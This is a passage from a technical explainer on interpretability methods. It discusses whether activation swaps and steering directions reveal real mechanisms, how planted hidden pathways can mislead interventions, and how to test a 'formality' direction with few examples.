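The disagreement is largely about whether a model's parts are natural boundaries for an explanation. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that rotating the toy network's axes can give the "illusory" direction the role of h₃. They argue that real models have meaningful parts, such as layers, which rule out arbitrary rotations. Wu and colleagues see the supposed illusions as facts about how networks spread information across many units. They also find the GPT-2 evidence weak, because swapping along the feed-forward direction made the model switch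 to the wrong name only 4.2% of the time. Makelov and colleagues had argued that removing nearly half of the preference is a lot for one component, since several components may share a signal.

Another experiment by Makelov and colleagues is probably the strongest evidence for an illusion. When they replaced the feed-forward layer's weights with random numbers, they could still find a direction, and its effect was even larger. A successful activation swap is therefore weak evidence of what the layer has learned. But Wu and colleagues' example shows that splitting a direction into connected and disconnected parts isn't a reliable test by itself.

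### How often interventions use hidden pathways

Swaps can go wrong by producing activations that ordinary texts don't. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, illustrate this with activations that fill a disc of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc. Such changes are harmless if later layers ignore them, but they can activate hidden pathways. This would undermine the claim that the model normally uses a direction for formality, but not the claim that pushing along that direction makes the text more formal.

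In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every unmodified test prompt, and Liu and Chen switched them off to see which interventions depended on them. In one task, they used distributed alignment search to look for a direction that would change "he" to "she" or the reverse. With three of the four kinds of planted pathway, 81% to 100% of the successful interventions relied mainly on the pathway. The shares were lower for subject–verb agreement, at no more than 7% in GPT-2 but up to 76% in Qwen2.5-7B.

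Measuring how far the changed activations lay from ordinary ones didn't expose these cases. On the "he" or "she" task, successes that used a planted pathway tended to look more ordinary than genuine successes. Liu and Chen had more success with a test that keeps each later unit within its normal range for texts with the same output, then measures how much of the effect disappears. The test worked well when a pathway pushed individual units outside their range, but it was unreliable when only the combination of values was unusual.

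In unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions depended heavily on units outside their normal range. The main exception occurred when Liu and Chen prevented the search from using the most obvious directions in Qwen2.5-7B. About 30% of the successes on subject–verb agreement then showed signs of a hidden pathway. The true rates could be higher, because the test detected at most 2.6% of planted cases in which every unit stayed within its normal range.

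This is fairly reassuring for principal components, because PCA doesn't optimise for an effect on the output, but strong pushes are still risky. Liu and Chen also tested directions in the Pythia models that were found before they had planted anything, scaling the swaps by up to four times. With the same three kinds of pathway, between 39% and 63% of the successes on the "he" or "she" task relied mainly on the planted pathways.

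### Intervening when examples are few

A researcher may have only thirty texts for finding a direction, but can test its effects on as many new prompts as needed. For a direction described as "formality", twenty prompts on new subjects would be a reasonable start. If the description was based on steered text, these prompts should also differ from the ones that produced that text.

The model answers each of 20 prompts with and without steering toward the formal end of the direction. Someone who doesn't know which answer is which then picks the more formal one. If steering had no effect on formality, that person would pick the steered answer on at least 15 of the 20 prompts only about 2% of the time. The researcher can repeat the comparison with the opposite sign, several strengths and random directions. The researcher can also remove the direction from the activations to check whether the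 model relies on it without steering.

Success would show that the direction affects how formally the model writes, which ranking the original thirty texts cannot show. But a direction that mixes formality with length would also succeed. For example, if the direction is (0.8, 0.6) in tone and length, steering with λ = 5 adds 4 to tone and 3 to length. The answers would still become more formal, the effect would still grow with λ, and random directions would still have a much smaller effect.

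Even a direction for length alone might pass this test if the model tends to write longer answers more formally. The researcher can estimate a length direction from matched short and long versions of texts, then steer along it by 3, the amount of length in the mixture. If the mixture raises formality ratings by 2 points and length alone raises them by 0.2, length explains little of the effect. If length alone raises them by 1.8, "formality" is probably the wrong description, even if steering along the direction reliably raises the ratings.
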